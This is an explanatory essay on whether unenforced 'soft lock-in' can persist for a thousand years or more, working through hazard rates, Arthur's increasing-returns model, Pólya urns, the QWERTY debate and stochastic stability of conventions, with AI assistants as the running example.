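# Can soft lock-in last for thousands of years?

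## What is soft lock-in, and what would it take to last a thousand years?

Soft lock-in is entrenchment that nobody enforces. People are free to choose alternatives, but most keep what they have out of habit, because of the difficulty or expense of changing, or because they depend on it. Economists study soft lock-in in technologies and markets, and legal scholars in constitutions and public programmes. More recently, philosophers who write about the long-term future have asked whether a whole society could settle into an arrangement and keep it for a thousand years or more.

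Soft lock-in may decay, because an invention, a competitor or a generation with other tastes eventually upsets the arrangement. Or it may grow stronger, because each year of use adds reasons to continue, until people are so unlikely to abandon the arrangement that it is effectively permanent.

### Soft and hard lock-in

Suppose most people and offices come to delegate their decisions to AI assistants from one supplier. A household's assistant picks the insurance and the school, and a town hall's assistant ranks planning applications and drafts the budget. This is soft lock-in if hardly anybody switches to a rival assistant, even though rivals are still legal, a few are better, and anybody can sign up for one in an afternoon.

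The same example would become hard lock-in if the supplier refused to serve any office that also used a rival, or if the government accepted tax returns only from the supplier's assistant. Customers would behave much as before, but someone able to prevent the alternatives would now be doing so. This change from soft to hard lock-in is called hardening. Extreme cases of hard lock-in look very different from a software market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes leaders whose loyal automated armies and bureaucracies let them rule with a much smaller coalition of human supporters.

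In the *Yale Law Journal*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) draw a similar distinction between two ways politicians make their victories "stay won". In formal entrenchment, a legal rule makes reversal difficult, while in functional entrenchment, the winners reshape politics so that reversal becomes unlikely even though the law permits it. The parallel is loose, because functional entrenchment is usually a deliberate strategy and soft lock-in doesn't need one.

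Three ideas from economics explain why the customers stay. The first is the switching cost, the money, time or skill a user loses by changing. The town hall's assistant holds ten years of case files, the staff have learned how to word requests to it, and nobody there remembers how to draft a budget by hand. Switching costs can also rise because the present arrangement improves. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that if scientists use AI mainly to work faster within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive. A scientist who abandons one then gives up more, even though no one has forbidden the others.

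A product or practice has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. If the neighbouring town, the builders and the insurers all use the same assistant, their dealings go more smoothly. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models the payoff from delegating as $U = P(n)/C + rn$, where $n$ is the number of people who delegate, $P$ is how often the delegated decision succeeds, $C$ is the effort it takes, and $r$ is the benefit from each additional adopter. The model assumes that $P$ falls as $n$ grows, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to check. As long as $rn$ grows faster than $P/C$ shrinks, each user's payoff keeps rising even though delegated decisions succeed less often.

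Path dependence means that the outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. For example, the supplier may have won because it signed up one large ministry a few months before its rival did. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which an earlier choice rules out some later options rather than just making them harder to choose. By that definition, the assistants would count only as path dependence because the rivals are still available, which is why this kind of lock-in is called "soft".

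Beliefs can be locked in as well as products. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models people and AI systems that learn from one another's opinions. With $N$ agents and trust levels $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between the human and the AI side, the outcome depends on whether $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 1. The group's belief converged on the truth at 0.9 but settled on a false value in all 15 simulations at 1.1, even though nobody in the model suppresses the truth. The lock-in is irreversible because the model holds trust fixed, but real people sometimes stop trusting a source.

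### Three definitions of lock-in

The best-known philosophical use of the term comes from Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on existential risk, meaning the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. The assistants do not meet this definition if we consider each customer separately, because any one of them could easily leave this afternoon. The definition can still apply if we read "impossible" collectively. The same book describes an "undesired dystopia", in which people dislike their world but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate on changing it. The collective reading covers customers who would all like to leave but are each waiting for the others, though not customers who are content.

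Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's wording in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that a definition based on ability requires deciding who has which options, which is hard for, say, an artificial mind designed to dislike certain changes. They use probability instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far less uncertain afterwards. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations.

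This definition covers people who could change course but do not. If such an observer would confidently predict that the customers will stay, it doesn't matter that they could leave. But the definition also groups together cases that most people would want to keep apart. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

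In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the title's term to "lock-in". He looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole duration, and predictably change the expected value of the future. He argues that definitions of lock-in that require a state to be impossible to leave miss cases where powerful people could alter society but never will, and he counts these among the central cases.

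MacAskill is mostly thinking of rulers who keep choosing the same thing. Their subjects may have no choice at all, so many of his examples are hard lock-in. With the assistants, by contrast, millions of ordinary customers could change course but don't. If civilisation lasts for millions of years, his second condition is also much harder to meet than lasting a thousand. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires only that a feature stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer, though it grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise.

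Soft lock-in, then, is better defined by how likely people are to go on as they are than by whether they are able to change. One can at least try to estimate that likelihood.

### The wash-out objection

Some people who care about the far future doubt that any kind of entrenchment matters to it. They argue that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods, because later events outweigh them and the distant future looks much as it would have anyway. The evidence for this is mostly historical, since civilisation has changed constantly and it is hard to name many past choices whose effects have lasted.

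People who hold this view usually make an exception for extinction. Ord's essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats existential catastrophes as the clear exception because they could happen in our own time, they rule out any later recovery, and concerted human action could prevent them. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it looks. He estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species rebuilding civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth stays habitable. Someone who is sure that the effects of everything else wash out should therefore worry that the effects of extinction partly do too.

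His main reply is that past flux does not guarantee future flux. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it still ends in one slot. This example shows only that flux can end, and he needs particular mechanisms to argue that it will. Several of these (institutions that an artificial general intelligence enforces, a single world power that wants to keep its position) involve an enforcer. So even if his reply succeeds, it supports hard lock-in more than soft lock-in, in which the assistants' supplier has to survive the same flux without blocking anyone.

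### The arithmetic of duration

The wash-out objection amounts to a claim about the hazard rate, which is the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The half-life is the time by which the arrangement has a 50% chance of having ended. If the hazard rate $h$ is constant, the chance of surviving $n$ years is $(1-h)^n$, which gives the following figures.

| Constant hazard per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
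|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | practically nil |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.007% | about 10,000 years | 93% |

An institution with a hazard of 1% a year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, though most people would call it secure because it has a 99% chance of surviving any given year. A half-life of 10,000 years needs a yearly hazard near 0.007%, or roughly 1 in 14,000. If innovation, competition and generational change together keep the hazard anywhere near 1%, that is enough to make the wash-out objection correct on the thousand-year scale.

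The hazard can rise, fall or stay constant with age. In *The Lindy Effect*, Cook (2012) says that people have a rising hazard because they age, atoms have a constant one, and technologies seem to have a falling one. In the standard falling case, the hazard is $c$/age for some constant $c$, and the chance of surviving from age $s$ to age $t$ is $(s/t)^c$.

A 50-year-old arrangement with a hazard of 1% this year could have very different chances of lasting another thousand years, depending on how the hazard changes. If the hazard stays at 1%, the chance is the 0.004% in the table. If it falls as 0.5/age, which is also 1% at age 50, the chance is $(50/1050)^{0.5}$, or about 22%. The two cases look the same today, but their chances differ by a factor of about 5,000. In the second case, survival depends on how many times the age doubles, so an arrangement that reaches age 50 is as likely to reach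 100 as one that reaches 1,000 is to reach 2,000.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of old things to have long futures. In one popular version, a thing's expected remaining life is about equal to its current age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technologies might emit signals, shows that if expected remaining life is always $a$ times current age, lifetimes must follow a power law. In the notation above, $c = 1 + 1/a$. The popular version has $a = 1$ and so $c = 2$, which gives the 50-year-old arrangement only a 0.2% chance of lasting another thousand years. That is still about fifty times the chance under a constant 1% hazard, even though this arrangement starts with a hazard of 4%.

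Even if the hazard falls as $c$/age, every arrangement eventually ends, because the yearly hazards add up without limit. With $c = 0.5$, the 50-year-old arrangement has about a 0.7% chance of lasting another million years. An arrangement can last forever only if its hazard falls faster than this. If the yearly hazards have a finite sum and each is below one, the arrangement has a positive chance of never ending. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and each year's hazard is 1% smaller than the last. The hazards then sum to 1, and the chance of lasting forever is about 37%. MacAskill's phrase "lock-in escape velocity" describes this sort of process, in which a short period of secure power makes a longer one possible.

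Whether soft lock-in decays or compounds therefore depends on whether the hazard falls, and how far. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) models firms whose failure rate declines with age but levels off above zero, partly because some causes of failure strike firms of any size. If an arrangement's hazard falls but levels off at 0.5% a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is below 1%, however steep the early decline.

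Historical data can also show a hazard that falls with age even if no arrangement becomes sturdier. Suppose half of a large group of arrangements have a constant 5% chance of ending each year, and the other half a constant 0.1% chance. At first about 2.6% of the group ends each year. After a century nearly all the fragile ones have gone, so the rate among the survivors is 0.13%. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) shows the same process in a model of infant mortality, where the hazard falls with age because the frailest die first. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, argues more generally that the Lindy effect appears even when every individual hazard is constant or rising, provided that one is unsure how large the hazard is. An arrangement's great age is therefore decent evidence that it was durable all along, but much weaker evidence that arrangements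 become more entrenched as they age.

Soft lock-in can matter even if it doesn't last a thousand years, because the arrangement may harden into one people can't leave before they drift away. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make institutions lasting millions of years feasible, and they note that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. If the customers have a 1% chance each year of drifting away to rivals, and the supplier has a 0.1% chance each year of gaining the power to stop them, hardening comes first about 9% of the time, almost always within a few centuries.

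### What is it that lasts?

The "it" in "it lasted a thousand years" can mean the holder, the arrangement or the trace. The holder is whoever occupies the leading position, here the firm that supplies the assistants. The arrangement is the pattern of having one dominant supplier, whichever firm that is. The trace is the difference the arrangement makes to later outcomes, perhaps after it has ended. For example, town halls might still sort cases into the first assistant's categories long after they have all switched to other systems or gone back to human clerks.

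An arrangement can be much more durable than its current holder. Suppose the supplier has a 2% chance of failing each year, and nine times out of ten a single successor takes over its whole customer base. The firm's half-life is then 34 years. The arrangement ends only when a firm fails and no sole successor follows, which has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, so the arrangement's half-life is about 346 years and its chance of lasting a thousand years is 14%. A long list of failed market leaders is very little evidence about whether the next market will also have one leader.

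Traces, by contrast, usually fade gradually. An advantage that halves every 69 years shrinks to about a 23,000th of its original size after a thousand years, the same figure as for the constant 1% hazard. This is the purest form of wash-out. But a trace can outlive every institution that carried it. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether any person or regime does. He gives the example of the United States and China competing to become the dominant world power. Even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition, the long-run future could still differ depending on which country had won.

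## How does a choice that nobody enforces become hard to leave?

Switching costs and network effects explain why customers stay with a dominant supplier, but not how that supplier came to dominate or whether its dominance has to last. The economist W. Brian Arthur addressed both questions with a model simple enough to solve by hand, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Most later arguments about lock-in start from that model.

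### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time. Each newcomer chooses one and keeps it for good. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, the other half are of type S and naturally prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Every earlier adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next person, for example because engineers improve a machine by seeing it in use. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

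| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $a_R + r n_A$ | $b_R + r n_B$ |
| Type S | $a_S + s n_A$ | $b_S + s n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$, $b_S > a_S$, and $r$ and $s$ are positive. A type S newcomer chooses A only if $a_S + s n_A > b_S + s n_B$, which rearranges to

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is the strength of the natural preference for B, divided by the value of one more adopter. Likewise, type R newcomers give up A once B leads by more than $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

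Suppose A and B are two AI assistants, and type R customers naturally prefer A while type S customers prefer B. Each customer values their preferred assistant at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier customer of an assistant adds 0.2 to its value. The natural preference is worth 2, so a lead of 10 customers cancels it if ties go to the leader. While the lead is below 10, all newcomers follow their own tastes, so A's lead rises by one when a type R arrives and falls by one when a type S does. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like a running count of heads minus tails. A lead of 10 for either assistant is an absorbing barrier, because from then on both types choose the leader and its lead grows with every arrival.

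Let $p(x)$ be the chance that A eventually captures the market from a lead of $x$. The next adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by 1, so $p(x)$ is the average of $p(x-1)$ and $p(x+1)$. It is therefore a straight line from 0 at $x=-10$ to 1 at $x=10$, which gives $p(x) = (x+10)/20$. A lead of 5 gives A a 75% chance. The expected number of further adopters before capture, $T(x)$, is one more than the average of its two neighbours and is zero at both barriers, so $T(x) = 100 - x^2$. From a level start, one assistant captures the market after 100 adopters on average. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses the same preferences in a worked example but adds only 0.1 per adopter, which moves the barriers out to ±20 and raises the average to 400 adopters.

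A lead of 5 in this example is pure luck, because five more type R than type S customers happened to arrive. Luck matters much less when one type is more likely to arrive than the other, a case that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* covers. With barriers at 10, A wins about 88% of the time if 55% of newcomers naturally prefer it, and about 98% of the time if 60% do.

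After capture, the chance that the arrangement ends is zero, and the leader's advantage keeps growing. When A leads by 10, a tiny subsidy would win the next type S customer for B. A thousand customers later, the subsidy would have to be 200. This is why Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concludes that marginal taxes and subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

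If $r$ and $s$ are negative, returns diminish, and the barriers reflect the lead instead of absorbing it. Hydroelectric power is one of Arthur's examples, since each new dam uses up a good site and makes the next one costlier. When A gets too far ahead, even customers who prefer A choose B, and the same happens in reverse when B leads, so the lead shrinks again. A lead that never exceeds 10 is negligible among a million adopters, so both shares tend to one half. With constant returns there are no barriers, but the lead grows only roughly with the square root of the number of adopters, so the shares again tend to one half regardless of early luck.

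### The Pólya urn

Early luck can also have permanent effects in a model with no point of no return. The Pólya urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance that the next ball is black always equals the current share of black balls.

After two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained two black balls, one of each colour, or two white balls. (The chance of two black balls is $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$, and the same goes for white.) Likewise, after $n$ draws, every number of added black balls from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. The final share of black balls can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. In any single run, though, the share settles, because one more ball barely changes it once the urn holds a million. If 70 of the first 100 balls are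 black, the final share will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 70%. If 7,000 of the first 10,000 are, it will typically be within half a point. Both colours always have some chance of coming up next, however, so no state is absorbing.

The share stays in place because the many old balls never leave the urn. If we also threw out a random ball at every step, so that the total stayed fixed, the share would never settle at 70%. It would drift until every ball was the same colour.

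Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski generalised the urn by letting the chance of adding a black ball be any function $\pi(x)$ of the current share $x$. Other mathematicians arrived at the same model independently, as Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, recounts. The expected change in the share from one ball to the next is

$$E[x_{n+1} - x_n] = \frac{\pi(x_n) - x_n}{n+1}.$$

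The share tends to rise where $\pi(x)$ is above $x$ and fall where it is below, so if the two are equal only at separate points, the share can settle only at one of those points. Such a point is stable if $\pi(x)$ is above $x$ just to its left and below $x$ just to its right, because the share then tends to return after a small deviation. In the original Pólya urn, $\pi(x) = x$ everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall and can end up anywhere.

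Franchini describes a version in which each new customer asks at least three earlier customers what they bought and follows the majority. With three, $\pi(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, so a product with a 60% share has about a 65% chance of being chosen by the next customer. Its lead therefore tends to grow, and one product almost surely ends up with the whole market. If 10% of customers toss a coin instead, the stable shares become about 94% and 6%. The losing product keeps a few customers indefinitely but never catches up, which is probably closer to most real markets than a complete monopoly. If more than a third of customers toss a coin, an even split becomes the only stable outcome.

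The $n+1$ in the formula also makes early accidents slow to reverse. For a given gap between $\pi(x)$ and $x$, growth from 1,000 to 10,000 customers moves the share only about as far as growth from 100 to 1,000.

### What makes capture permanent?

Capture lasts forever in Arthur's model because the model leaves out new options, replacement purchases, errors and coordinated switching. Adding each of these has a quite different effect.

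A new option can end the lock-in, but it may have to be far better. If 1,000 people use assistant A, a newcomer who naturally prefers A values it at 210, of which 200 comes from the other users. To win over that newcomer, a third assistant with no users would have to be worth more than 210 by itself. The figure is high because each additional user adds 0.2 without limit. If the benefit from other users stopped growing at 20, an entrant worth a little over 30 would be enough. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if their payoffs level off at different heights.

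Having to buy a replacement doesn't by itself lead people to switch. Someone whose assistant expires while 999 others still use A will choose A again. But if only current users count, A's lead can't exceed the number of users, so its advantage stops growing and a sufficiently good rival can overcome it. Railways show how a standard can outlast its equipment. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle, and Puffert reports that more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, though none of the original gauge-specific equipment remains in service. Railways almost never replace their track and rolling stock at the same time, so each new piece has to fit the existing equipment.

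Occasional errors don't undo capture in a market that keeps growing. If 5% of newcomers choose the trailing assistant by mistake, the lead still grows by an average of 0.9 users per newcomer, and the chance that a lead of 10 ever falls to 9 is only about 5%. In a market of fixed size, enough errors will eventually coincide to reverse the lead, though this can take an extremely long time.

Coordinated switching is a more serious threat to the leader. If A leads by 30, 21 type S newcomers who agreed to choose B would cut the lead to 9 and reopen the contest. But the first of them would give up 4 by choosing B and never get it back, because in Arthur's model a payoff depends only on earlier adopters. Someone would have to provide 42 in total to compensate the whole group.

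Foresight alone doesn't prevent lock-in. Arthur finds that rational expectations about what later customers will do can make it worse, because people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it before it has much of a lead.

### Would somebody pay for the switch?

Usually, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, if the alternative is really better. They start from a second example of Arthur's, in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A pays 10 to each of the first ten adopters, and its payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B pays only 4 at first, but its payoff rises by 3. Newcomers who compare only the current payoffs all choose A, even though B would give the larger total once more than 70 people had adopted. With 100 adopters, the totals are 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090,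 apparently because they count an eleventh group of ten.)

They answer that somebody may own B. The owner can subsidise early customers and charge later ones more, as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district. In the example, doing this from the outset would cost 90, with 6 going to each of the first ten customers and 3 to each of the next ten. After that, B is at least as attractive as A. If the owner waits until A has 100 users, the cost rises to 510. Even then, the owner could recover this from about sixty further customers by charging each the difference between B's payoff and A's. A delayed switch is therefore much more expensive, but it can still be profitable if enough customers are yet to come.

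Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is someone who parts their hair on the left once and does so for life.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- In the third degree, people know of a better option (or did when they chose) and could reach it for less than it is worth, yet they don't take it.

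Only third-degree path dependence would show that markets had failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because whoever organises a switch to something better can profit from it. Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for about two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. The VHS machines recorded for four hours and Betamax for two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. This is decent evidence that a modest advantage can beat an early lead when both products have owners who promote them. It is weaker evidence against Arthur's model, since Betamax may never have been far enough ahead to reach the barrier where lock-in begins.

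The best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because typing schools taught it first, offices bought the machines that typists knew, and learners then had more reason to train on them. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's claim about the typing schools. If the advantage is that small, QWERTY shows that early events can fix a standard for more than a century, but it is weak evidence about whether people would put up with a large loss.

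David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that a process is path dependent if it cannot shake free of its own history, whether or not the result is wasteful. He uses lock-in to mean that a system has entered the region around a stable outcome and will leave only if something outside disturbs it. One of his examples of a disturbance is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the regulatory regime of the American telephone industry and so helped bring about the break-up of AT&T.

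David also thinks the third degree is incoherent. If everyone would gain from a switch even after paying to arrange it, rational people would already have switched, so the definition covers only situations that cannot last. More importantly, he objects to ignoring a loss just because it is now too expensive to fix. People might have been able to avoid it cheaply at the start, when the switch in the example above cost 90 rather than 510. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, adds that it is circular to conclude that no switch was worthwhile because none happened, since this assumes that markets correct their own failures.

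Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that large, obvious losses attract people who can profit from ending them, but this requires that somebody be able to collect the profit. Nobody owns the side of the road people drive on, and a patent that expires after twenty years gives its holder little reason to pay for benefits that arrive over centuries. A government might organise the switch instead, and David complains that his critics overlook this.

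Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are entirely right, their argument limits only how much people can lose from an unenforced arrangement, and one that does them little harm could still last indefinitely. David observes that people also patch bad arrangements long before the losses become large enough to justify leaving. Firms and governments mostly repaired software that could not handle the year 2000, at a likely cost he estimated at $300 billion. Other conventions, such as clocks running clockwise, need no patching because the alternative was never better. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, including the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral. Arthur dates the end of that practice to about 1550, and nobody since has stood to gain much by reviving it.

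David doesn't expect most arrangements to be as durable as the keyboard and the railway gauge. He treats these as idealised cases, and thinks that political, cultural and physical events usually disturb stable arrangements more often.

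## How long does escape take when people sometimes deviate?

In Arthur's model nobody escapes after capture, because every newcomer is certain to pick the leader. Real people sometimes make mistakes, try something out of curiosity, or don't know what everyone else is using. If each person has even a small chance of deviating, there is a tiny chance that enough of them deviate at once to overturn the arrangement. A state that was absorbing then lasts for a long time but not forever. Quite small differences in the assumptions can change the wait for escape from a few years to longer than the age of the universe.

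### The wait for enough deviations

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, published models of how accidents move a population from one convention to another. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010) surveys both. A convention here is a state in which everybody makes the same choice and anyone who changed alone would be worse off. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, everyone deals with everyone else equally often. People who reconsider their choice usually pick whatever works best against what the others are doing now, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ they do the opposite.

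Suppose 20 offices exchange files, and each uses either assistant A or assistant B. B is better if everyone has it, but it can't open files made with A, whereas A can open files made with B after some trouble. One of Weidenholzer's numerical examples has payoffs that fit this story:

| | Other office uses A | Other office uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Office uses A | 3 | 2 |
| Office uses B | 0 | 4 |

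If a share $x$ of the other offices use A, the average payoff is $3x + 2(1-x) = 2 + x$ from A and $4(1-x)$ from B. A is at least as good as B once $x$ reaches 40%.

Now suppose all 20 offices use B, and each has a 5% chance of trying A in any period. If fewer than eight try it in the same period, they all go back to B. If eight or more do, the rest follow. (In the full model, eight is a borderline case that depends on who reconsiders first.) The chance of escape in a given period is

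$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 2.86 \times 10^{-6},$$

and the expected wait is one divided by this, or about 350,000 periods. The same formula gives very different waits for other error rates and populations.

| Offices | Error rate | Deviations needed at once | Expected wait in periods | Wait if a period is a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 8 | 2,400 | 6.6 years |
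| 20 | 5% | 8 | 350,000 | 960 years |
| 40 | 5% | 16 | 33 billion | 91 million years |

Doubling the error rate shortens the wait by a factor of about 145, because eight deviations must happen at once and each has become twice as likely. Doubling the population lengthens the wait by a factor of about 94,000. If $m$ people must deviate at once and the error rate $\epsilon$ is small, the wait grows roughly like $\epsilon^{-m}$, which is exponential in $m$. With 100 offices and a 5% error rate, the wait is about $10^{25}$ periods, which is longer than the age of the universe even if each period lasts only a second.

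Young's version depends less on everyone deviating in the same period. In each period, two people meet, one from each side of a market (a buyer and a seller, say), and each responds to an incomplete sample of recent deals. If each looks at ten past deals, and four that break the convention are enough to change their minds, then a run of four such deals can start a change, however many traders there are. Short memories therefore make a convention easier to leave.

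### Looking settled for a century

Mathematicians call the state of the 20 offices quasi-stationary, meaning that until the offices escape, their behaviour follows a steady pattern with no sign that it will end. On average, one office deviates per period. If a period is a day, five or more deviate together about once a year, six or more about once in eight years, and seven or more about once in 80 years. Someone who kept records for a century would have a 90% chance of seeing every deviation die out, but the arrangement has only about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years.

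With 40 offices, the chance of an escape within a thousand years is about 1 in 90,000. A century of records would probably contain no escape in either case, so the records alone can't distinguish an arrangement that will probably end within a millennium from one that is permanent for all practical purposes. Nor does the arrangement's age help, because the hazard is constant. (Recovery from small deviations may slow down first if something is gradually weakening a convention, but nothing is weakening this one.)

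### Which convention wins in the long run?

Over a long enough time the offices will switch from B to A and from A to B. Once everyone uses A, 12 of the 20 offices have to deviate together to bring B back, and the expected wait is about 47 billion periods. The offices therefore spend more than 99.999% of their time on A, although each would earn 4 on B and earns only 3 on A. Economists call A stochastically stable, meaning that the offices spend a non-negligible share of their time there even as the error rate shrinks towards zero.

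A is the long-run outcome because it is safer. Someone whose partner is equally likely to use either assistant gets 2.5 on average from A and 2 from B. Game theorists call this property risk dominance, and it determines the long-run outcome of two-option games like this one in both 1993 models. Random errors eventually undo an arrangement, but they move people towards whichever arrangement is harder to dislodge, and that one may be worse for everyone.

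However, this prediction can fail if people deviate more often when they are dissatisfied, an objection Weidenholzer attributes to James Bergin and Barton Lipman. Suppose users of A deviate with probability $\epsilon$ and the happier users of B only with probability $\epsilon^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, users of A deviate twenty times as often (not twice, as Weidenholzer says). In a population of 101, leaving A still takes 60 deviations. Leaving B takes 40 of the rarer deviations, which are together as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, so B is now the stable convention. With 20 offices, the lower deviation rate would raise the wait to leave B from 350,000 periods to about $5 \times 10^{15}$. This matters for soft lock-in because contented customers have little reason to experiment.

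Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong raise a different objection, which Weidenholzer also describes. The prediction can reverse if we add a third option so bad that nobody would choose it on purpose. Suppose an office occasionally catches a computer virus that does twice as much damage to trading partners who use A as to those who use B. If the damage is large enough, a single infected office makes B the better choice for everybody else, and they all leave A without 12 simultaneous errors. So the wait for independent mistakes is best read as an estimate of how long an arrangement would last if nothing larger disturbed it first.

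### What shortens the wait

The waits above are so long partly because every office deals with every other. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, finds that history largely determines what people do in large populations where everyone deals with everyone else, but that it may matter much less when people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the offices stand in a ring and each exchanges files only with the two nearest offices on each side. An office needs 40% of its neighbours on A to prefer A, so two of its four are enough. If three adjacent offices try A in the same period, each has two neighbours on A and keeps it. The offices just outside the cluster also have two neighbours on A, so they switch too, and A spreads around the ring.

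With a 5% error rate, three adjacent offices try A together about once every 420 periods in a ring of 20, and about once every 210 periods in a ring of 40. When every office dealt with every other, the corresponding waits were 350,000 and 33 billion periods. In a ring, a larger population does not protect the convention, because it has more places where a change can start.

The ring does not similarly help offices leave A. An office on A prefers B only if at least three of its four neighbours use B, and an office at the edge of a cluster of B users has only two such neighbours. Weidenholzer shows that leaving A takes at least about one error for every three offices, or 100 errors in a ring of 300. Local contact therefore speeds up escape from a fragile convention but does little against a sturdy one. It applies better to the choice of a text editor, which people mostly make to suit their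 close colleagues, than to a file format that strangers need for dealing with each other, which is closer to the original model.

People may also respond to others whom they don't deal with directly. In an experiment reported in *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations*, reaching about 60% adoption took about a fifth as many steps when participants were also exposed to the influence of people socially close to them but not connected to them. Reaching 80% took less than a tenth as many.

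Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, shows that change is also faster when a population can move in small steps between intermediate steady states. In the example, eight simultaneous deviations take 350,000 periods. If four deviations instead led to a stable halfway arrangement, such as offices keeping both assistants, and another four completed the change, each step would take about 63 periods. The whole change would then take about 126 periods if nobody reverted in between.

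Switching costs can speed up escape. Someone who has tried the alternative by mistake may find that going back isn't worth the trouble, so deviations can accumulate instead of disappearing at the end of each period. But switching costs also discourage people from experimenting, and either effect could be larger.

Escape doesn't require a lucky coincidence if the alternative is far better. *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) models people who respond to their neighbours' choices but sometimes make mistakes, less often when the mistake would hurt them more. In any network, an innovation then spreads widely in fewer than 80 revision periods on average, provided that the error rate is at least 5% and the innovation is worth at least 150% more than the status quo. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues)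 extends this kind of bound to more kinds of networks, including those in which influence runs only one way.

A simple case shows why. Suppose everyone observes everyone, and the old option is worth 1 times the share of people using it, while the new one is worth $1+g$ times the share using that. If a share $x$ has adopted the new option, the next person to reconsider picks it with probability

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(1-(2+g)x)}},$$

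where $\beta \approx 2.94$ gives a 5% chance of picking it when nobody else has. As in the urn models, the share tends to rise wherever $\pi(x)$ exceeds $x$. If $g$ is 1.5, this is true until nearly everyone has switched, and half the population adopts within about seven rounds of reconsideration. If $g$ is 0.5, the new option stalls at about 10% of the population unless luck carries it past about 25%. If $g$ is 0.06, the largest advantage that Liebowitz and Margolis would allow the Dvorak keyboard, it stalls at about 8% and has to reach about 46%.

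These results agree with Liebowitz and Margolis that people tend to leave arrangements that are much worse than the alternative. But a gain of 150% is enormous, and in a large population a modest improvement can stay near its starting point for as long as a change with no benefit would.

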